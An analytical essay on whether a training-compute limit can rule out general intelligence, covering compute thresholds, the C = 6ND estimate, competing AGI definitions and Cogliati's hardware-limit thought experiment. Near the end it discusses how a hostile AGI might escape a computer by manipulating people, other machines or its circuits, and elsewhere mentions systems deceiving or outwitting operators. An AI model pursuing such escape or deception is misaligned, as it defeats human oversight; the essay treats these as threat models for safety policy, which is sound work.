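# Which capability threshold a compute-based exclusion of general intelligence must rule out

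## What a compute-based exclusion claims

A compute-based exclusion is an argument that a system trained with no more than a stated amount of computation cannot have a stated capability. People use such arguments because developers can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, but can test what a model can do only once it exists. Governments have set compute thresholds for the same reason. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified by default as posing a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A United States executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such thresholds as a first filter, partly because they think most models below them are "highly unlikely to pose risks of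 large-scale societal harm", which is a mild form of exclusion.

The claim that a training run of 10^24 operations cannot produce general intelligence is ambiguous, because "general intelligence" has several competing definitions. It could mean that the model will be unable to hold a conversation, do an accountant's job, or plan a cyberattack. The choice of definition determines whether the claim is true, false or empty.

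### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in its own version of scientific notation. FLOP/s measures how fast a chip performs these operations. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take a hundred such chips about a year, and longer in practice, because real training runs fall short of the rated speed. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the run would cost roughly $700,000.

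For a language model, two numbers give a good estimate of the total. The first is N, the number of parameters, which are the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts. The second is D, the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model processes during training. The usual approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP. The 6 comes from counting. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then requires a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens thus needs 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Nearly twelve such runs would fit inside 10^24. The approximation also does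 well on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020. Its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10^23, and Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 × 10^23.

A model ten times larger than another, trained on a tenth of the text, has the same C but will perform differently. The formula also does not include the quality of the text, which affects performance.

A limit on training compute does not limit how much a model is used after training. The owner of a small model can still run thousands of copies, or let one copy work on a problem for days. A single use of GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a trillion times less than training it did, but Pistillo and colleagues note that the total over millions of users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

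There is also no agreed standard for what counts as training. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. The EU's act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler prefer to count pre-training alone, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total. (Their figure dates from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training.) Yet they also report that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A regulator who needs only a rough filter can tolerate that uncertainty. Anyone who claims that 10^24 FLOP cannot be enough has to decide whether the claim still holds for a model that performs as if it had been trained with 2 × 10^25.

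### Five blanks

Written out in full, a compute-based exclusion has five blanks:

> No system trained by a method in class A with at most L FLOP, and given no more help after training than E, will reach capability threshold T. The speaker holds this with confidence p.

L is the compute limit. A is the class of algorithms, which might be "methods published by 2020" or "every method that could exist". E is the allowance for elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, further training or extra computation at run time to get the best performance from a finished model. T is the level of ability that the speaker rules out. p is the speaker's confidence, which often goes unstated when the claim is worded as "cannot". That word may stand for a mathematical proof or for a hunch held with 70% confidence.

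A little notation shows how the blanks interact. Let C_min(T, A, E) be the least training compute with which some method in A, followed by help within E, reaches T. This is the necessary compute. The exclusion is then the claim that

P( C_min(T, A, E) > L ) ≥ p

Widening A or E can lower C_min but never raise it, so an exclusion that holds for one year's methods may fail for the next year's. Raising T can raise C_min but never lower it, provided that any system that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one. That condition often fails. A program can beat every human at chess and be unable to write a sentence, so ruling out one skill does not necessarily rule out another that people find harder.

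Suppose now that L is 10^24 FLOP, A is every method published so far, E is ordinary prompting and p is 95%. Only T changes:

- *Write a page of grammatical English.* The exclusion is false, since GPT-3 did this with less than a third of the compute.
- *Play the strategy game StarCraft II at grandmaster level.* False again. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so in 2019 with about 10^23 FLOP, by the estimate that Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses.
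- *Predict the toss of a fair coin better than chance.* True, and just as true at 10^40 FLOP. Compute has nothing to do with it.
- *Match the best human specialist at every cognitive task there is.* Very probably true, but a system could miss this mark by failing at one obscure craft and still be excellent at breaking into computer networks.
- *Do a week of a software engineer's work unaided.* Nobody can settle this one by looking at the compute limit. It needs evidence about what models of that size can do.

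The same speaker could say "10^24 FLOP is too little" in all five cases and sound equally sure.

The class of algorithms raises a different problem, because methods keep improving and the same number of FLOP produces more ability each year. One fix is to state L in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, so that runs from different dates can be compared. If a new method matches GPT-4's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) with a quarter of the operations, each operation under that method counts four times. However, the factor depends on how performance is measured. Loss may give one value and an exam-style benchmark another, and Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which to use or on when in a model's life to measure it. If the measure is the same test that defines T, the exclusion is circular, because "too little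 effective compute to pass the test" then means little more than "unable to pass the test".

### Necessary and sufficient compute

An amount of compute is sufficient for a capability if some method reaches the capability with it. If one method succeeds with S FLOP, the minimum compute required, C_min, is at most S, though a tenth of S might also have been enough. An exclusion must show that C_min > L for some amount L, which means that no method in the class, including those nobody has tried, can reach the capability with L FLOP or less.

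Most estimates based on the human brain describe how much compute would be enough, though people often quote them as minimums. The best known is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His main method estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. A second scales up from parts such as the retina, whose work machines can already approximate. A third derives a ceiling from the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. He treats a fourth, based on the brain's communication bandwidth, only briefly. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

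Both numbers are upper bounds on the compute a machine would need. Carlsmith says his methods don't directly show the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required. Even if he is right about 10^15, a machine with a thousandth of that speed might still match the brain. His figures are also rates of compute for running a system, whereas an exclusion concerns the total compute for training one. In an example Carlsmith cites, an image classifier needed about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and 10^19 to train.

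His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed for training. One of her reference points, the lifetime anchor, multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by the roughly one billion seconds (about 32 years) that a person takes to reach peak productivity. The product is 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the opening example. This is the compute that one kind of learner uses, with a brain that evolution had already shaped, so it doesn't show that a smaller run must fail. If anything, it suggests that 10^24 FLOP would be enough for a machine that learns as well as a child. Cotra doubts that current methods learn that well. Partly because GPT-3 processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, she centres her estimate under the lifetime anchor a thousand times higher. She gives the lifetime anchor hypothesis a weight of only 5%.

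The evolution anchor is the highest. It estimates the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons at about 10^41 FLOP (10^16 seconds at 10^25 FLOP/s). Cotra thinks it about 90% likely that this amount or less would be enough to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, meaning roughly one that could raise world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. This estimate, too, concerns how much computation would be sufficient. Holden Karnofsky, in a plain-language summary of the method, likewise treats its more extreme milestones as strong signs that transformative AI will be feasible once computing reaches them.

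Cotra's final result is harder to classify. She combines her anchors into a probability distribution over the minimum compute that a transformative model would require, given 2020 algorithms. The lower tail of this distribution looks like an exclusion, but its low probabilities owe little to biology and come mainly from an adjustment Cotra made by hand, based on an argument about markets. AlphaStar's training run used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a run of that size, or a few orders of magnitude larger, could have transformed the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and gave the argument less weight at higher levels of compute, down to none at 10^27 FLOP.

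This argument does address necessary compute, and it is reasonable but narrow. It rests on what companies had tried by 2020 with the algorithms of the time, and its threshold T is an economic upheaval. A model could fall well short of T and still do a great deal of damage, and the argument was already somewhat weaker at 10^24 FLOP.

### From compute to risk

Most people who offer an exclusion care about safety, so they need to draw a conclusion about harm from a number of operations. Heim and Koessler say that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because none of these correlations is perfect.

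The link from compute to loss rests on scaling laws, which are curves that researchers have fitted to past models. These curves may not continue to hold, and a different architecture or training method can reach a lower loss with the same compute. The link from loss to capability is looser. Models have got worse at some tasks as they grew, and their ability at others has seemed to jump, sometimes only because the test gave no credit for nearly right answers. Improvements after pre-training add ability without adding pre-training compute. Whether a capability then leads to harm depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and how well institutions cope with an emergency. Compute is an even weaker guide for specialised systems. AI tools for biology, such as those that predict protein structures, generally need about a hundred times less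 compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more.

Heim and Koessler can accept all this because they want a filter, which is still useful if it sends some harmless models for inspection and misses an occasional risky one. They would have regulators follow it with direct tests of capability. An exclusion has no second stage, so each link must hold for every system under the limit, and doubts about the links compound. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the three links, with independent doubts, should be about 73% sure of the conclusion.

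The speaker can shorten the chain by choosing an earlier T. If the exclusion stops at a value of the loss, the speaker has only one link to defend, but the listener learns only that the model will be somewhat worse at predicting the next word. Extending the exclusion to a particular harm gives the listener a more useful answer, but the speaker must then defend all three links. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) works through the same quantities in the other direction, starting from risk instead of compute. It advises companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then identify the capabilities at which risk would exceed that level, and base decisions mainly on those capabilities because direct estimates of risk are still unreliable.

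## Why "general intelligence" makes the claim trivial or unprovable

A speaker who fills the blank for T with "general intelligence", or its longer form artificial general intelligence (AGI), has not yet chosen a capability. An exclusion that leaves the matter there runs into a dilemma, which has these premises:

1. An exclusion tells the listener something only if T describes an ability that a system could turn out to have or to lack.
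2. On a demanding reading, general intelligence means being better than humans at every cognitive task. No known training run has produced that, so nothing contradicts the exclusion. But a system can fall short of this standard and still be dangerous.
3. On a weak reading, it means being competent at a wide range of tasks. Existing models are, so the exclusion is false for any compute limit at or above what those models needed.
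4. If the speaker names no reading, no observation can count for or against the exclusion.

The bare claim is therefore useless for safety, false, or untestable. Writing C_min(X) for the compute necessary to reach level X makes premises 2 and 3 easier to check. Let D be the demanding threshold, W the weak one, and H a level below D at which a system becomes dangerous. On the demanding reading, the exclusion means that C_min(D) > L, where L is the compute limit. Since H is easier to reach than D, C_min(H) may lie anywhere up to C_min(D), including far below L. On the weak reading, a single model that reached W with M FLOP refutes every exclusion with a limit of M or more.

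A speaker can avoid making the claim trivial or unprovable by choosing an intermediate definition and stating it exactly, for instance "matches the median skilled adult on 90% of this published list of 500 tasks". This is a good threshold, but the list and the required score define it completely, so the speaker could drop the words "general intelligence" without changing the claim.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, shows how widely the meanings of "general intelligence" vary. It reviews nine earlier definitions, then proposes grading systems by performance, which compares them with people who have the relevant skill, and by generality, the range of tasks at which they reach that performance. An Emerging AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A Competent AGI reaches at least the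 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an Expert AGI the 90th, and an Exceptional AGI the 99th. Artificial superintelligence, the top level, outperforms every human. A compute-based exclusion may well be true of one level and false of the level below.

### True but irrelevant

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

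In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty is meant to prevent a still stronger capability, superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient for this if governments adopted it today, which implies a compute-based exclusion with superintelligence as T. They also account for the class of algorithms by proposing to restrict research into better ones.

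They also say in the same report that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capability levels. The two statements are consistent because they are fairly confident about C_min(D) but admit they don't know C_min(H), which is the position premise 2 describes. They set the limit low to allow for this uncertainty.

Several kinds of AI might lie between H and D. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists strategically important kinds that could arrive before or after AGI. One could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic. Another could plan and carry out a long cyber campaign against power grids or financial systems. The paper's definition of AGI is less demanding than the Forecasting Research Institute's, since it only requires matching a well-educated adult, but the paper still does not treat the absence of AGI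 as a sign that these other systems are absent. Morris and colleagues also worry that a system could be dangerous if it acquired strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning.

The demanding reading still has some merit. Morris and colleagues expect most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, to emerge at the Exceptional and superintelligent levels, and the risks at lower levels to come mostly from human misuse. Someone who fears only a machine that could overpower everyone would therefore learn something from a sound exclusion of superintelligence. But "better at every cognitive task" is the wrong threshold even for that purpose, because a system could outwit its operators while remaining poor at crosswords. Scher and colleagues themselves want to stop well short of that threshold, before any AGI can automate AI research,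 because such a system could speed up the path to superintelligence.

### False on the weak reading

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It contrasted AGI with the systems of the day, each of which worked in a narrow domain such as Atari games, board games or driving. At that time, "10^24 FLOP cannot produce AGI" was a substantive claim even on a fairly weak reading, because nobody had built a counterexample yet and somebody might later do so.

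Five years later Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as Emerging AGI. Meta published Llama 2's size, which ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with each version trained on 2 trillion tokens. The smallest matches the earlier worked example of 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the largest took ten times as much, so every version took less than 10^24 FLOP. If the speaker meant Emerging AGI, the exclusion is false.

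One can object that "emerging" AGI is AGI in name only. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, however, argued in 2023 that such models already were AGI because they could discuss many subjects, work in several languages and pick up tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality without performance is not enough, and that a model that does mathematics unreliably does not yet qualify.

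By 2026 the case for a counterexample was stronger. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They informally define a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where all four authors work, describes their argument. General intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability, because individual humans lack most of these. The evidence falls into three ascending tiers: adequate conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that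 leading language models have passed the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

Philosophers who discussed the comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were often unpersuaded. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines AGI by what humans can do but dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias, even though controlling a body is something humans can do. The comment also compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when asked and could still count as intelligent. Will Conner found this too hasty and suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations.

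These objections may succeed, and the weak reading doesn't prove that AGI exists. But to defend the exclusion on this reading, the speaker has to win an argument about bodies, goals and the meaning of intelligence, and the number of operations in the training run is irrelevant to that argument.

### Untestable when nobody says which

Leaving "general intelligence" undefined lets a speaker defend the claim on one reading and use it on another. If someone points out that Llama 2 was trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, the speaker can reply that it is not *really* generally intelligent, which is true on the demanding reading. The speaker can then say that a new training run of that size is safe because the system won't be generally intelligent. But that reassures people only if they assume the weak reading and take it to mean that the system will lack any broad competence.

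People at the centre of the field have given up on a sharp boundary for AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. A contract, however, needs a condition that both sides can tell has been met. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered AGI to be an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Their agreement also once let OpenAI's board end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI achieved, but according to *Why there is no AGI*, a personal newsletter by natlikethat, the companies have since replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032.

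OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 started a similar dispute. The company said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar interactive environments. Earlier that year, the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the benchmark, had recorded scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with its standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Even so, the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it is, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

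More testing on ARC-AGI-3 would not settle this. Marcus had earlier described AGI as intelligence with flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, and had proposed five tasks to test for it, including following a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. A model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and fail all five. The two results for Astra also show that the allowance for elicitation, the blank E, can matter as much as T, since the same model on the same day scored 37 percentage points higher with different supporting software.

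### True by definition

An exclusion can also be true merely because of how the speaker defines the term. To test for this, we can keep the system's design the same, raise the compute limit to something absurdly large, say 10^40 FLOP, and ask whether the exclusion has become any less certain. If it hasn't, the exclusion doesn't depend on compute. The exclusion of a program that predicts fair coin tosses fails this test, as do exclusions of general intelligence under several popular definitions.

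Marcus's kitchen test requires cooking, which a language model with no robot attached cannot do, however large its training run. Consciousness is a slightly different requirement. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. If no program can be conscious, the size of the run does not matter. If some can, a speaker needs a way to tell which, and Morris and colleagues note that there is no scientific agreement on how to do that. Tim Maudlin raises a similar problem on Daily Nous. He argues that a large enough look-up table could return the right answer to every typed question without being intelligent at all, so intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone. If he is right, a measured ability is never enough to show intelligence, and an exclusion stated in terms of intelligence is about how a system works inside.

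Learning after deployment is the most common requirement of this sort. Developers usually fix a language model's weights when training ends, but two related proposals for grading autonomous AI base their top levels on improvement that continues after that point. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) places an ordinary language-model agent at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. To reach level 2, a system must, among other things, show a positive rate of self-improvement for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) reserves the label "AGI" for level 4, where self-improvement is sustained and autonomous across many kinds of test. A network whose weights and surrounding software never change will fail this requirement however many FLOP it uses.

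The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is more detailed, and part of it has the same property. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and speed. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's profile was very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from recent experience.

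That zero caps the total at 90% for any model that cannot store new experience, however large the training run. A long context window or a searchable archive doesn't raise the cap, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that hide the missing ability. They suggest that a real solution might be a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. So anyone who excludes AGI by their definition because current models lack this ability is relying on a design limitation, which an engineer could remove, perhaps without a larger training run. The missing 10% is also poor evidence of safety, since a model that cannot store new experience may still have every ability it needs for an attack.

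Definitions based on economic impact fail the test for another reason. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI is not a milestone* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, AI Snake Oil, 2025) argues that this describes the state of the world, not a property of a system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. If the law forbids that, the AI cannot do the researcher's job, even with 10^40 FLOP.

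### One model, six verdicts

gpt-oss-120B is a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues put its training compute at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in their treaty. It reads and writes only text. Suppose somebody had said before its release that 5 × 10^24 FLOP was too little for general intelligence. The table applies six definitions to the model. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions and from the model's design, since the proposals' authors did not grade it.

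| Definition | What a system must do | Does gpt-oss-120B qualify? | Could more compute alone change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI, Morris and colleagues | Equal or slightly beat an unskilled human across many non-physical tasks | Yes, because weaker models did | Already met |
| Chen and colleagues | Do almost all cognitive tasks a human can, with breadth and depth | Arguably: it converses well, but its expert work and lack of sight are open to dispute | Possibly |
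| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Undecided, for want of an agreed list of tasks | Possibly |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Not while it handles only text |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten abilities | No, about 70% at the very most | No |
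| *The Geometry of Benchmarks* | Keep improving itself without help | No | Not while its weights and software stay fixed |

The figure of 70% comes from subtracting 10% each for visual processing, hearing and long-term storage, because a text-only model with fixed weights loses nearly all of those points. It would lose more in practice, since several of the working-memory and speed tasks use pictures or sound.

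A "yes" in the third column refutes the exclusion, but a "no" does not establish it, because another method might have succeeded with the same compute. This problem affects all thresholds, but it is worst for general intelligence, because the model fails the definitions that give a "no" mostly because of its design. Those definitions provide no trend for estimating how much compute would be enough.

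The third row is marked "undecided" because the definition is incomplete. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open which tasks belong in the test and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and below 100%. A later paper from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. The taxonomy helps with choosing tasks, but a threshold also requires a pass mark.

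### Clear non-cases

A defender of the bare claim could reply that vague words are still useful. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but three grains certainly don't. Chen and colleagues accept that general intelligence has no sharp boundary and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they hold that people recognise the clear cases. Humans have it, in their view, and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though the calculator calculates better than any human. According to Morris and colleagues, finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level.

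This is right about individual systems. One can inspect a calculator and rule it out. But an exclusion also covers systems that don't exist yet and so can't be inspected. The speaker needs to show that all of them will be clear non-cases, and a task that today's model fails is little evidence about next year's model.

There are also many unclear cases. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, and others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent successor with the same design. It would play chess better than any human by downloading and running a chess program, but it could not learn a new skill from experience. They think it would arguably satisfy some definitions of AGI but probably fail badly at many real tasks. People want to know about systems like this, and informed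 observers will keep disagreeing about them.

The reply can be made rigorous, because a denial that uses a vague word is safe if it holds on every reasonable reading of that word. For general intelligence, this means the denial must hold on the weakest reading.

### Excluding the weakest reading

Suppose the speaker explicitly claims that no run below L will produce even an Emerging AGI. This claim avoids both kinds of triviality. It is testable, and if true, it would have some bearing on safety, because a system that cannot match an unskilled person across ordinary tasks is unlikely to run a complicated operation alone. However, the claim requires a much lower compute limit.

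Morris and colleagues class Llama 2 as an Emerging AGI without distinguishing between its versions. If every version counts, L has to be below 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If only the largest does, L has to be below 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Those figures are for the methods of 2023, and later methods need less. As an illustration, if the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the lower figure would fall to about 10^22 FLOP in three years. A single A100 chip could do a training run of that size in about a year at its rated speed, for around $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The proposed treaty requires no approval or monitoring for training below 10^22 FLOP.

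The exclusion may be true for runs that a hobbyist could afford, but it does not cover the runs that worry governments. Even a hobbyist's run could be dangerous, since specialised biology tools can do harm without being general. To cover algorithms that nobody has invented, the compute limit has to be lower still. Whether it would have to be as low as a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, depends on what every possible program could do.

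### If AGI is not a milestone

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold has special significance. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and it quickly affected the war and world politics. They expect no such unmistakable event from AGI, and they think its economic effects will take decades because firms, workers and laws adapt slowly. A company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives policymakers nothing to act on. By the same reasoning, an assurance that a training run is too small to produce AGI gives them nothing to act on either.

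Their argument about safety rests on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, and power, which is what its surroundings allow it to affect. People can keep even a very capable system under supervision because they control its surroundings, and the argument is that commercial incentives, backed by regulation, will lead them to do so.

This is a good reason not to treat "AGI" as the line between safe and dangerous, but a weaker reason to stop asking about capability. Supervision has to work for as long as a system is in use and for everyone who has a copy, and anyone can download gpt-oss-120B. People want exclusions because a sound exclusion of a particular harmful ability would hold however careless the user was. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. They think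 it might bring sudden changes, and they call for early warning systems to detect it. But they add that AGI definitions don't capture this ability, and that either AGI or recursive self-improvement could arrive long before the other.

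## Exclusions that cover every possible algorithm

The widest exclusion is the claim that a machine is too small for general intelligence whatever program it runs. Of the five blanks, A is then every program that anyone could ever write, so no later discovery can overturn the claim. Joshua Cogliati defends a claim of this kind in the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*. He observes that people can use uranium safely because the field of nuclear criticality safety studies how to avoid accidental chain reactions. No comparable field studies how large a computer must be before an unknown program on it could become an uncontrollable AGI.

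Cogliati uses a science-fiction story to explain why he wants to cover every program. Astronomers find a damaged alien probe carrying plans for computers of several sizes and programs to run on them. Nobody can tell what the programs do, and the aliens may know far better methods than humans do. He asks whether any computer is so small and slow that people could run the programs on it without worry.

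### The AGIT function

Cogliati would like a function, AGIT(architecture, time, flops, memory), that returns "true" if a computer with those resources could take off into an AGI and "false" if it could not. ("Flops" here means operations per second, not total operations.) He doubts that anyone can define the function for every machine, but thinks a partial one would still be useful. He thinks the answer is probably "true" for a top-ten supercomputer of 2023 running for a year. He thinks it is very probably "false" for a Commodore 64 (about 25,000 FLOP/s and 64 KiB of memory), however long the program runs.

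Those last words mean that the Commodore 64 claim rests on the machine's memory rather than its compute. A Commodore 64 left on for about 1.3 trillion years would perform 10^24 operations, and AGIT would still return "false". The claim therefore gives no compute limit for a larger computer.

Some questions about programs have no general solution. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Cogliati points out that this result concerns machines with infinite memory, whereas real machines have finite memory. A 64 KiB memory holds 524,288 bits and so has 2^524,288 possible states, a number with nearly 158,000 digits. Tracing every program through all of these states is possible in principle but not in practice, and it would still require an exact description of the behaviour to look for.

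### Fluency and simulation as stand-ins

Cogliati asks what a hostile AGI would need to escape, rather than defining general intelligence. It could manipulate people, the physical environment or other computers. Computer viruses have manipulated other computers for decades, so he treats that as a way to gain resources for the other two. Manipulating people probably takes fluent language, and manipulating the environment takes some ability to simulate it. He argues that no program can escape from a computer that has room for neither ability. He limits the claim to a single machine, because enough Commodore 64s in a network might achieve AGI. Even with one machine, he would take precautions such as a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, in case a program used the circuits as a transmitter.

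His argument about language starts from a typical adult vocabulary of about 20,000 words. A plain list of 10,000 English words already takes 75,880 bytes, more than the machine has, and the program would also need definitions. Language software often represents each word by at least a hundred numbers, and at one byte per number only about 650 words would fit. His argument about simulation uses a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules. Each molecule needs three vectors of three 4-byte numbers for both the start and the end of the simulation, or 72 bytes. The total is 72,000 bytes, slightly more than the machine has.

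Each sum rules out only one way of storing the information. An exclusion has to rule out every way, because an amount of compute known to be sufficient may not be necessary. Storing each number in 2 bytes would halve the cube to 36,000 bytes. A program could build words from stems and endings instead of listing them all, and Cogliati says only that the vocabulary won't fit "without compression". Nor is either task clearly necessary for doing harm. A swindler can manage with far fewer than 20,000 words, and an engineer can design a bridge without tracking molecules. The sums therefore don't prove the conclusion about the Commodore 64, though it is very plausible.

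### From almost certainly safe to almost certainly dangerous

Cogliati grades five computers. The last column gives his main reason for each verdict.

| Computer | Memory | Speed (FLOP/s) | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 2.5 × 10^4 | Almost certainly safe on its own | No room for fluent language or useful simulation |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of 1975 | 8 MiB | 1.6 × 10^8 | Probably safe from accidental AGI | Nearly half a century of use has produced none |
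| Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer | 4 GiB | 1.35 × 10^10 | Unknown, but thousands together are probably dangerous | It can run some language models |
| IBM's Watson, as of 2011 | 16 TiB | 8 × 10^13 | Probably dangerous | It could have trained Google's chatbot LaMDA within a year |
| Top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 TiB | 6 × 10^16 | Almost certainly dangerous | It has three times the speed of one estimate for the brain |

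The first and last machines differ by a factor of 2.4 × 10^12 in speed and about 17 billion in memory. Cogliati says he doesn't know how to reduce this margin, though better theory might reduce it.

The verdicts in the table cover different classes of algorithms. The verdict on the Commodore 64 is meant to hold for every possible program, including the aliens'. The verdict on the Cray-1 covers only programs people might stumble on, because the evidence for it is that programmers have had such machines for decades without creating an AGI. Cogliati adds that evolution has not produced general intelligence in the fruit fly, whose brain has about 50 million synapses. Cotra's argument from markets relies on the same type of evidence. The verdict on Watson assumes current or near-term techniques.

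The reason given for Watson also probably contains a mistake. Cogliati assumes that LaMDA was trained at 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 57.7 days, or about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in total. But LaMDA has 137 billion parameters, so by the formula C = 6ND that would be enough compute for only about 750 million tokens, while the slightly larger GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. He most likely used the speed of one chip in a large cluster. If LaMDA was trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, Watson would have needed about a century to train it.

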